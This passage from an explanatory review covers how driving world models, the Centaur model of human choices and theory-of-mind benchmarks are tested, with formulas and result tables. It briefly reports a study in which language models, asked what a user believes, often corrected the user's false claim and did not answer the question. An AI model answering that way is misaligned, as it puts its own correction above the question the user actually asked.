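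For one network, MultiPath++, the average minADE rose only slightly, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But this average hides larger changes in both directions, because the forecasts improved in about 43 per cent of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction:

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |minADE after deletionᵢ − original minADEᵢ|.

For MultiPath++, the error changed by 0.141 metres, or 37.5 per cent of its original value. For the other networks, it changed by between 25 and 35 per cent. The error changed very little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

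The networks were more sensitive to causal road users than to irrelevant ones. Deleting the causal ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. Deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 metres, so part of the effect may arise because almost empty streets are rare in the training data. Some of the altered forecasts broke the rules of the road layout. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks had been using other vehicles to infer where the road was, even though they also received a detailed map.

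*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that the labellers judged road users one at a time but the test removes them in groups. Cars that have no influence individually might matter together, in which case removing them should change the forecast. A car can also be useful evidence without being a cause. If the cars in the next lane all slow down, a sensible forecaster might infer a hazard ahead and expect the ego vehicle to slow down too. Removing those cars removes the evidence, so a changed forecast doesn't always mean the network relies on a shortcut. A forecast that breaks the road's rules when the network has the map is still an error under either objection.

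Training can reduce the problem. When the researchers randomly deleted stationary road users during training, one version of MultiPath++ became more accurate, and its average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. More training data also helped.

### What closed-loop tests add

In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices move the car, and the planner must then handle the situation that results. A planner that brakes only when the brake light is on would soon crash. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recommends two closed-loop suites, nuPlan and Bench2Drive, for tests in which other road users react.

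NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, is a compromise between the two methods. It simulates the planner's chosen path for four seconds, but the other road users don't react. Its score for a scene is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12,

where NC measures the avoidance of collisions for which the car is to blame and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC stands for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress along the route and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a zero for NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. This is a better measure of safe driving than distance from a human's path. But if the planner pulls out in front of another car, the simulation can't show whether the other driver would have braked.

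Simulators that let other road users react need a model of those reactions, and a planner's passing result in simulation is only as reliable as that model.

### How ReactDrive models reactions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReactDrive*, set out to build such reactions into a video model. They define "self-reactivity" as the ability to work out how others will respond to a given ego action, and to show those responses, without anyone specifying the others' paths in advance. ReactDrive extends Cosmos3, Nvidia's general world model, with a module that predicts other vehicles' movements:

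1. An encoder processes 13 recent video frames and the ego vehicle's path, both past and planned.
2. The new module predicts the position and velocity of up to 16 nearby road users for each of the next 48 frames, which cover 4.8 seconds.
3. A second encoder turns these predictions into one token per frame.
4. The video generator uses the tokens, together with the recent frames and the planned path, to draw the future.

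During training, the researchers compare the module's predictions with the paths that other road users took. If an engineer changes the ego vehicle's planned path, the module calculates new paths for the other road users.

Wang and colleagues used recordings from Waymo and nuPlan to test the videos. The table gives the Waymo results for Cosmos3, ReactDrive and ReactDrive without the new module. Lower is better in every row.

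| | Cosmos3 | ReactDrive without the module | ReactDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles, ADE (recorded ego path) | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Other vehicles, FDE (recorded ego path) | 2.58 | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Ego vehicle, ADE (edited ego path) | 2.37 | 2.19 | 1.86 |
| Frames flagged for a possible collision (edited ego path) | 0.47% | 0.45% | 0.26% |
| Image realism (FID, recorded ego path) | 23.11 | 23.47 | 23.64 |

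The module accounts for all of the improvement in the other vehicles' ADE, but most of the improvement in their FDE occurs without it. Ranking the three models by image realism would have reversed their order, as with the video generators that produced convincing but wrong outcomes.

The errors of 1.03 and 1.14 are in box heights, not metres. A program draws a box around each vehicle in the generated and real videos, measures the distance between the centres of the two boxes, and divides it by the height of the box. This makes the score much more sensitive to sideways errors than to errors along the road. For example, a real car might be 1.5 metres tall and 20 metres ahead of a camera that is 1.5 metres above the ground. Generating the car 10 metres too close gives an error of only 0.5, while generating it 10 metres too far to the side gives an error of 6.7. The score therefore barely registers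 braking, one of the most common reactions in traffic, when the braking car is straight ahead. It also leaves out any vehicle that the program can't match between the two videos.

Wang and colleagues calculate this error only when the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, because the recording shows only how other road users responded to that path. A model in which nobody reacts to the ego vehicle could still score well if most recorded drivers simply continued on their way. The improvement from 1.14 to 1.03 is evidence that ReactDrive predicts ordinary traffic better, but not that it predicts how others would react if the ego vehicle acted differently.

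### What the 96 per cent preference measures

The researchers relied mainly on human judgement to evaluate edited actions. Thirty-four raters compared pairs of videos with the same opening and the same ego manoeuvre, one from ReactDrive and one from one of five other models. Raters preferred the way other road users responded in ReactDrive's video in 598 of the 623 completed comparisons (96.0 per cent), which covered 50 scenes.

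Wang and colleagues pool the results across all five models, some of which produced badly distorted vehicles, so ReactDrive's win rate against Cosmos3 alone is unknown, though it is probably still high. If each model appeared in about 125 comparisons, ReactDrive would have won about 80 per cent of those against Cosmos3 even if all 25 of its losses were to that model.

The raters judged whether a response looked appropriate, and several responses may look appropriate even though that driver would have made only one of them. The raters also preferred ReactDrive's visual quality in 91.8 per cent of comparisons, which may have affected how they judged the reactions.

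The lower collision rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The rate counts frames in which another vehicle appears in the area just ahead of the ego vehicle. If an engineer commands a dangerous lane change, a realistic simulation should sometimes show a collision. A simulator in which other vehicles always made way would have a collision rate of zero, but planners trained in it would learn to drive recklessly.

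Adding 500 ReactDrive videos to a planner's training data raised its NAVSIM score from 83.8 to 85.1, while adding 500 Cosmos3 videos left it at 83.8. In this one comparison, the ReactDrive videos were useful for training. But NAVSIM's road users don't react, so the gain is not evidence that ReactDrive's road users react correctly.

### How recordings can teach the wrong reaction

ReactDrive's design also allows a version of the brake-light mistake. Its module uses the ego vehicle's whole planned path, including what that vehicle will do later, to predict how other vehicles will move. In recordings, a driver often stops because the car ahead has stopped, so the ego vehicle's future stop is evidence about the car ahead.

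Suppose the car ahead stops in 80 per cent of the recordings in which the ego vehicle stops. When an engineer orders the ego vehicle to stop for no reason, the car ahead should carry on as usual and stop in, say, 10 per cent of cases:

P(car ahead stops | ego stops) = 0.8,

P(car ahead stops | do(ego stops)) = 0.1.

A network that has learned the first probability will often show both cars stopping. This looks natural and causes no collision, so a rater could easily approve of it. Having learned that probability would also help the network predict recorded paths, where the association holds.

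The mistake could be dangerous in a lane change, for example. Human drivers tend to move over when they can see that the driver beside them is making room. A network trained on their recordings may learn that people make room for lane changes, and then predict that they will do so even for a planner that moves over without checking.

Wang and colleagues did not test for this, so it remains possible. The recent video frames may contain enough information about the other drivers to prevent it. Researchers could check by assigning manoeuvres to the ego vehicle at random in a simulator where other drivers react.

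### The red car that should still emerge

Engineers also ask what would have happened in a particular recorded drive if the ego vehicle had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle approaching a junction when a red car emerges from a side street. If the ego vehicle had accelerated, the red car should still have emerged over the next second, because its driver had no time to react. But when the researchers gave video models the frames from before the red car appeared, along with an instruction to accelerate, the red car was missing from the generated videos.

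Let H be the frames before the two versions diverge, F⁺ the recording of what happened next, a′ the alternative action and Y the resulting video. Let w stand for everything about the situation that affects the outcome, including whether a car is waiting out of sight. The usual method, which Zhang and colleagues call direct prediction, samples from

p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw.

The counterfactual question asks for

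p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw,

where Y_a′ is the video that would have resulted from a′ on that occasion. The only difference on the right-hand side is what the model knows about w. If a car emerges after one in ten histories like H, even a perfect traffic model should show it in only a tenth of its direct predictions. Once the recording has shown the red car, it should appear in almost every answer to the counterfactual question.

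Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: use H and F⁺ to infer w, including the red car and when it set off.
2. Action: replace what the ego vehicle did with a′.
3. Prediction: work out what follows from w and a′.

No real recording shows what would have followed from a′, so Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay the same situation exactly. They ran each of 186 cases three times. In the first run, the ego vehicle followed its original path and the event occurred. In the second, it accelerated, slowed or stopped while everything else stayed the same, which gave the true counterfactual, P. In the third, it followed the same altered path but the event was removed, which gave the video they call U.

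Write s(Ŷ, P) for the similarity between a generated video Ŷ and P, as measured by an image-recognition network, and let Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U). The main score, the recovered fraction, is

Rec(Ŷ) = [Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)].

It is 0 for a video identical to U, 1 for a video identical to P, and 0.5 for a video equally similar to both.

Zhang and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and DrivingWorld, comparing direct prediction with a simple version of Pearl's procedure. This version estimates the distance of each object in the recording, redraws the scene from the ego vehicle's new position, and uses the unchanged video model to fill in whatever the recording didn't show.

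| | Direct prediction | Using the rest of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, car emerging from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Vista, all cases | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld, car emerging from a side street | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DrivingWorld, all cases | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The generated videos also looked more like the true counterfactual. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, fell from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld.

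### What the simulator leaves out

Most of the improvement came from redrawing the recording. When the researchers redrew it but kept direct prediction's output for the remaining gaps, the recovered fraction was already 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. The method therefore supplies missing evidence but doesn't show that the video models can reason about it. The low scores for direct prediction don't prove that the models understand traffic badly either, because their input contained no information about the hidden car.

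The recovered fraction is also less specific than it appears. When the researchers used footage from a different case with a similar event, Vista still scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the correct footage under the same conditions, so the score mostly reflects that some car emerged. The substitution did show up in the visual difference, which rose from 0.225 to 0.564.

The largest restriction is that every other road user in these simulations follows a script. Each test covers only the second after the ego vehicle changes its action, and drivers need about that long to react, so scripting them is reasonable over such a short period. But the benchmark therefore doesn't test how road users react. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that over longer periods their method would preserve behaviour that should have changed. For instance, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had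 slowed down would keep walking.

To answer a question about a longer period, a model would have to infer facts about the other people, such as whether a driver had noticed the ego vehicle, and then predict how those same people would have responded. Replaying each scene in a simulator with reactive drivers could give the true answer, but only for the simulated drivers, who may not behave like real ones.

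### Whether planners respond to altered scenes

Interaction also depends on how the ego vehicle responds to other road users. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 models that do not generate video: ten driving models that explain a scene in words and plan a path, and three general vision-language models.

The benchmark classifies visible objects in nuScenes scenes by their influence on the ego vehicle. At a junction, a green light is active because the ego vehicle proceeds in response to it. A pedestrian beside the crossing is dormant because the ego vehicle would stop if the pedestrian stepped into the road. A parked car with no such influence is a distractor. The researchers used these labels to produce 7,285 questions, such as whether the ego vehicle would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

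The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of questions correctly, while guessing would score 45.8 per cent. Eight of the ten driving models did worse on distractors than on active objects. Similarly, Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant cars could change forecasts.

Chembu and colleagues also report that a model's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how closely its planned path matched the human driver's (r = −0.1). But with only 13 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Still, the model with the most accurate paths, UniDrive-VLA (ADE 0.68 metres), came seventh on the questions.

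When the researchers described a change to the scene and asked for a new path, UniDrive-VLA's error rose to 2.90 metres. Other models overreacted or barely changed their paths. Nobody drove through the altered scenes, so a language model with planning tools produced the reference paths, which the researchers checked for collisions and for leaving the road. A planner that chose a different but sensible path would also receive a large error, so these figures are weaker evidence than the errors on recorded paths.

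### Waymo's "what if" simulations

Waymo proposes asking whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done. If the simulation replays that driver's recorded movements, the driver takes the gap that the Waymo car left by yielding, and the two may collide where the real driver would have braked. If the simulation generates new behaviour for the driver, it may replace an inattentive driver with an attentive one.

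The company's post doesn't explain how the system deals with this. It says the model stays realistic and consistent on a new route, where methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene fail because parts of the view are missing. That claim is about how the simulation looks, not how other road users react.

Engineers can also set the behaviour of other road users themselves instead of having the world model predict it. They could test the Waymo car against a driver who brakes, one who hesitates and one who never gives way, without knowing which kind of driver was actually there. This is a sound way to find weaknesses in a planner, but it can't show how often each reaction would occur, which engineers need to know to estimate the risk of driving on.

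Waymo is unusually well placed to measure how other road users react to a car's behaviour. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and it controls the software that determines when they yield. If Waymo randomly assigned its cars slightly more or less assertive versions of that software, within safe limits, the difference in how people responded would be an effect of the cars' behaviour. The company could then check whether its world model predicts the same difference.

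## Predicting people's choices, goals and beliefs

A driving model must predict how a stranger will react from only a few seconds of movement. Psychologists can record hundreds of choices by the same person and control the instructions, options and rewards. Their experiments can therefore test more closely whether a network that predicts people's choices has learned how they decide.

### Centaur and its training data

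*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as text, covering subjects including gambling, memory, learning and planning.

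In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, describes the first tree, records which key the participant pressed and how many points resulted, and continues in this way to the end of the session. Fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of Llama's own, and counted errors only on the participants' responses. Centaur therefore learned to estimate

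p(cₜ | instructions, s₁, c₁, r₁, …, sₜ),

where s is what the participant sees on a trial, c is the choice and r is the result.

### Held-out participants and unfamiliar experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent. If a model assigns probability p to the choice a person made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower is better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks. They also tested Centaur on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain.

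| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models | Guessing evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested | see below |

The score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64 per cent probability to the choice people made, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

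The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because each cognitive model used the same parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to a participant whose earlier choices were, say, unusually cautious. Psychologists normally fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. The cognitive model did badly with three slot machines partly because the researchers had fitted it to a task with two.

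Centaur predicted people's answers to logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, but still poorly. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept all five, a model that gave each answer equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a planning task. They fitted a linear formula that predicted activity in each brain region from the network's activity, then tested it on a separate part of the scans. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. In a second comparison, with five people reading short sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the layers.

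Like a probe, the formula shows what information Centaur's activity contains but not how the network uses it. That information could include what the participant has just seen or is about to choose.

### When Centaur makes the choices itself

Predicting the next choice in a human transcript is easier than behaving like a person for a whole experiment, because each prediction starts from the person's real earlier choices rather than the model's own. In a game with two slot machines, a rule that always repeats the participant's last choice is wrong only when the participant switches machines. If the same rule plays the game by itself, it never switches, just as the planner that relied on the brake light never braked.

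Binz and colleagues had Centaur play three games and fed its choices back into the prompt. Psychologists call this an open-loop simulation, but driving researchers would call it closed-loop because the model's choices affect what happens next.

The most informative of the three was the two-step task. Participants look for treasure by choosing one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other ship's. If a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the participant finds treasure there, someone who just repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again. Someone who plans will switch to the other ship, which usually flies there. Centaur's simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as human participants do. This is better evidence than a good average score, since a single typical strategy could not have produced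 that range.

Namazova and colleagues found much less human-like behaviour in a slot-machine game in which the odds swapped once, at trial 50. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but when the models played it, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, while Llama adapted more normally. In some runs Centaur never changed machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

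No people took part in that comparison, however. The researchers generated the "participants" with the Rescorla-Wagner model, which updates the estimated value V of a machine after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

They set α to 0.5, so each unrewarded choice halved the machine's estimated value. The experiment therefore shows that Centaur behaves differently from this formula. But people change machines several trials after such a swap, so the runs in which Centaur never changed machines also differ from human behaviour.

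The two teams also disagree about the horizon task, in which participants have either one or six free choices between two machines. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur didn't behave differently with one choice and with six, or improve over the six choices, as people do.

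Both findings could be right, because a player can match people's average reward without changing its strategy when the game gets longer. Binz's test for equal rewards was also lenient, since it allowed a difference of 3 points, slightly more than the standard deviation among the human participants.

Namazova and colleagues then tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it hadn't been trained on. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must notice when the rule changes. Centaur predicted human choices less accurately than a model designed for the task. When it sorted the cards itself, it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

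### A memory without human limits

In the New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur the first model to do so many tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition.

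One of their tests involves repeating a list of digits from memory. People can usually manage about seven. Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, reports that Centaur predicted people well on lists of the length used in its evaluation but could retain lists of up to 64 digits perfectly. With longer lists it kept either all of the digits or none, whereas people usually remember part of a list that is too long. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news article from Science, gives a figure of 256 digits. It also reports that Centaur could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

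The reaction-time result is the weaker objection, because Centaur only writes text and has no reaction time for the instruction to change. The digit test is more serious, because Centaur apparently learned how people respond to short lists without learning the memory limit needed to predict how they respond to long ones. Nothing in its design imposes a human-like limit, since every digit stays in the network's input.

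### Removing or replacing the instructions

If Centaur understands an experiment, its predictions should get worse when it no longer knows what the experiment is. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

- **No instructions.** Centaur saw only the record of what happened on each trial.
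- **No context.** Centaur saw only the sequence of choices, without the instructions, the options or the results.
- **Misleading instructions.** A command always to answer "J" replaced the real instructions.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. Even when it saw only the choices, it beat them on two. It predicted best with the original text in every case, so it did use the context. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

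The misleading instructions don't support that conclusion well. Centaur was trained to predict what a recorded participant will do, and the participants in these transcripts never received the command. Once one of them has pressed "I" a few times, even a reader who understood the command perfectly would see that this person isn't following it, and would go back to predicting from the trees. Researchers could test understanding better by scoring only the first choice, before any choice has contradicted the command, or by letting Centaur make every choice itself.

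The transcripts with only choices are more revealing. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a good predictor should use that pattern to do better than chance. But if Centaur can beat the cognitive models without seeing the task, beating them is not evidence that it has modelled how people do the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion by separating the task from the history of choices. Centaur could beat the cognitive models without the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models without the history. A fairer comparison would give the cognitive models the same information about each person's tendency to repeat.

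In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute notes that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and so haven't refuted the wider project, though he thinks they have shifted the burden of proof. The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication. When Centaur came out, Binz said it "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*).

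### From predicted choices to the process behind them

Even if Centaur behaved like a person in all these tests, it might reach its choices differently. Jeffrey Bowers compares this to analogue and digital clocks, which show the same time but use different mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour indicates a similar mechanism.

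Binz and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, and they give an example of how a good predictor could help. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, ranked by reliability, had rated them positively. The researchers developed a formula for these choices in three stages:

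1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
2. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
3. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and trusting the better experts.

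Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting gives A 1 point and B 2. The other method weights the experts, from most to least reliable, at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. If counting contributes 30 per cent of the average, A scores 1 and B scores about 0.86. The formula therefore favours A, whereas the strict rule chooses B.

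The new formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The formula scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the strict rule 181.7. Psychologists can read the formula and test it, which they can't easily do with Centaur's 70 billion parameters. But the formula describes only which product people choose. To find out whether people weigh the ratings this way, researchers would need other evidence, such as the order in which people look at them.

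Others have since used Centaur in place of human participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's simulated data as often hard to distinguish from human data, but recommends continual checks against real people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from 50 experiments on Centaur, with 25 simulated participants in each designed experiment. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with people and report that such theories can generalise to humans. This result is a good reason to use Centaur to find hypotheses, whether or not it thinks as people do. Researchers would still need human data to catch theories that fit only Centaur.

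### The cup that moves

Theories of choice often refer to what a person wants and believes, as well as what the person has done before. Past data may not distinguish an account that includes wants and beliefs from one based only on past behaviour.

Suppose an agent has crossed a room 200 times to fetch a cup, and the cup has always been on the left. A habit model predicts that the agent will walk left, while a goal model predicts that it will walk to the cup. If both models allow a 5 per cent chance of walking the other way, they give the same probability to every past walk. These walks therefore give no reason to prefer either model, and neither would another 200 with the cup still on the left.

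Now someone moves the cup to the right while the agent watches. The habit model gives the agent a 95 per cent chance of walking left, and the goal model gives it a 95 per cent chance of walking right. If the agent walks right, this favours the goal model by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.

If the cup moves while the agent is out of the room, the prediction also depends on where the agent believes the cup is:

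| Situation | Habit model | Goal model without beliefs | Goal model with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the left, as always | left | left | left |
| Cup moved right, agent watching | left | right | right |
| Cup moved right, agent absent | left | right | left |

No single row distinguishes all three models. An agent that walks left after the cup was moved out of its sight may have a habit or a false belief, so researchers also need to know what it does when it has seen the cup move.

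The habit model is sometimes correct. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported that rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing it after the food had become associated with illness, while rats with less training pressed it less. A network that predicts agents should therefore learn which of them pursue goals and which act from habit, and it can't learn this from recordings in which the cup never moves.

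### Goals and habitual paths in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Infants seem to expect people's actions to have goals. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy.

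Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon turned this kind of experiment into a test for networks, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, in 2021. Its animated videos show simple shapes moving around a small grid. In the preference test, an agent goes to the same one of two objects in eight videos, and the object stays in roughly the same place. The objects then change places, and the network sees two endings:

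- the agent takes a new path to its usual object;
- the agent takes its usual path and reaches the other object.

A network passes if its prediction error is higher for the second ending. In a similar test, an agent repeatedly goes around a barrier to reach its goal, and then the barrier disappears. The network should predict that the agent will go straight to the goal instead of repeating the detour.

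The networks that Gandhi and colleagues trained to predict the agents' movements did no better than chance on the preference test. In 2023 some of the same researchers compared such networks with 11-month-old infants on the benchmark. The infants expected agents to go to particular objects rather than places, and to take efficient paths. The networks' predictions did not match these expectations.

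In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the benchmark's tests with a different kind of model, which assumes that agents have goals and plan routes to them. It infers from the first videos which object an agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves. The result shows that the videos contain enough information to distinguish goals from habits. It doesn't show that a network could learn to look for goals by itself, because the designers built in the assumption that agents have them.

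### Machine Theory of Mind and the unseen swap

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others. The classic test is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Most children under four say the box, where the marble really is. Older children usually say the basket, because they take account of Sally's false belief.

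In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built a network called ToMnet to predict other artificial agents in a grid world. It has three parts:

1. A character network watches an agent's past episodes and summarises what is distinctive about that agent, such as which coloured object it prefers.
2. A mental-state network summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
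3. A prediction network combines both summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next move and which object it will reach.

In the false-belief test, the agents could see only the squares near them. Each agent had to visit a marked square and then go to its preferred object. While it was on the marked square, the objects sometimes changed places. An agent that saw the swap changed course, but one that missed it carried on towards the object's old position.

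ToMnet's input always included the true positions of all the objects on the grid. It still predicted that an agent would change course after a nearby swap but mostly not after a distant one. It had learned to separate the true scene from what affected the agent, although nobody had given it a rule for what agents can see.

Swaps occurred in about a tenth of ToMnet's training episodes, so it could have simply learned how agents react to them. To check, the researchers trained another version on episodes without any swaps. This version still distinguished between near and distant swaps, though less strongly in some cases. It must have learned the limits of the agents' sight from their ordinary movements, which is good evidence that it was not just repeating memorised reactions.

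However, a network could make the same predictions by using a rule that agents respond only to nearby objects, without keeping track of where an agent thinks an object is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that attributing beliefs is justified when it predicts behaviour well, but which rule a network uses matters when it must predict new agents. The distance rule would fail if, for example, a wall hid a nearby object or another agent reported where a distant object had gone.

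### Language models on false-belief stories

Language models' training data contains many versions of the Sally-Anne story, so the original is a poor test. In 2024 Michal Kosinski published results on 40 new false-belief tasks. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief was true, and reversed copies of all four. A model had to answer all eight correctly to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, and earlier models solved 20 per cent or fewer. A model that always picked the place where the object used to be would fail, because it would get true-belief versions wrong.

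Small changes to the stories can still cause failures. In 2023 Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A character who reads the label should believe the bag contains chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she expected chocolate.

Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues found in 2024 that models coped with such changes when the story spelled out the missing step, for instance that the character recognises what she sees through the bag. The models may therefore have been able to track beliefs but failed to work out what a transparent bag reveals, even though their errors look as if they inferred a false belief from a wrong label. As with FlipTest's video generators, a wrong outcome doesn't show which stage of the prediction failed.

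In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. When a third person held a false belief, the newer models were right 95 per cent of the time and the older ones 79 per cent. When the user held the false belief, accuracy fell to 62.6 per cent for the newer models and 52.5 per cent for the older ones. A user might write that they believe a false claim and then ask whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, but models often corrected the claim instead. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, fell from over 90 per cent on true beliefs to 14.4 per cent on false ones.

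The gap between the two kinds of question suggests that the models don't simply lack a concept of false belief. Developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, which could interfere with how they answer questions about what the user thinks. Whatever the cause, a high score on stories about Sally doesn't guarantee that a model will keep track of what its user believes.

Reasoning models aren't always better at such tasks either. Also in 2025, Andrei Lupu, Timon Willi and Jakob Foerster based a test on Decrypto, a game in which players give clues that their partner should understand and their opponents should not. They adapted two classic psychology experiments to the game and found that the leading reasoning models of the time did worse on them than older models did. Developers have since replaced the models behind all of these results, so the results show which kinds of mistake to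 look for but not how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In most of these tests, the model has to say where a character will look or what someone believes. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025) that such tests measure "literal theory of mind", which is predicting what another agent will do, but miss "functional theory of mind", which is choosing one's own actions sensibly in light of that prediction.

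Suppose an opponent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. After a few rounds, a model may predict "rock" every time.

| Model | Correct predictions | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts rock, plays each move equally often | 100% | 0 |
| Predicts rock, plays rock | 100% | 0 |
| Predicts rock, plays paper | 100% | 1 |

All three models pass the literal test, but only the last one uses its prediction. Riemer and colleagues ran repeated games of this kind between language models and partners that followed simple fixed strategies. The models could often predict their partner well but failed to adapt their own play. They resemble a network that encodes the state without using it, except that they can state their prediction in words.

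Adapting successfully doesn't prove that a model has predicted its partner, either. A program that has no model of its opponent, and only counts which of its own moves have won, will also learn to play paper. Like the habit model, it would fail when circumstances change. If the opponent announces a switch to scissors, a player who models the opponent can change to rock immediately, while the counting program has to lose several rounds first.

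## Agents that plan inside a learned model

Turning a prediction into a good move is easy in rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves. A robot arm has far more, so some agents search for a good one by running a learned model forward under many different actions and choosing those with the best predicted result. This is a harder test of the model than predicting recordings, because the search can consider actions that nobody recorded, including ones the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

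### How DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2 choose actions

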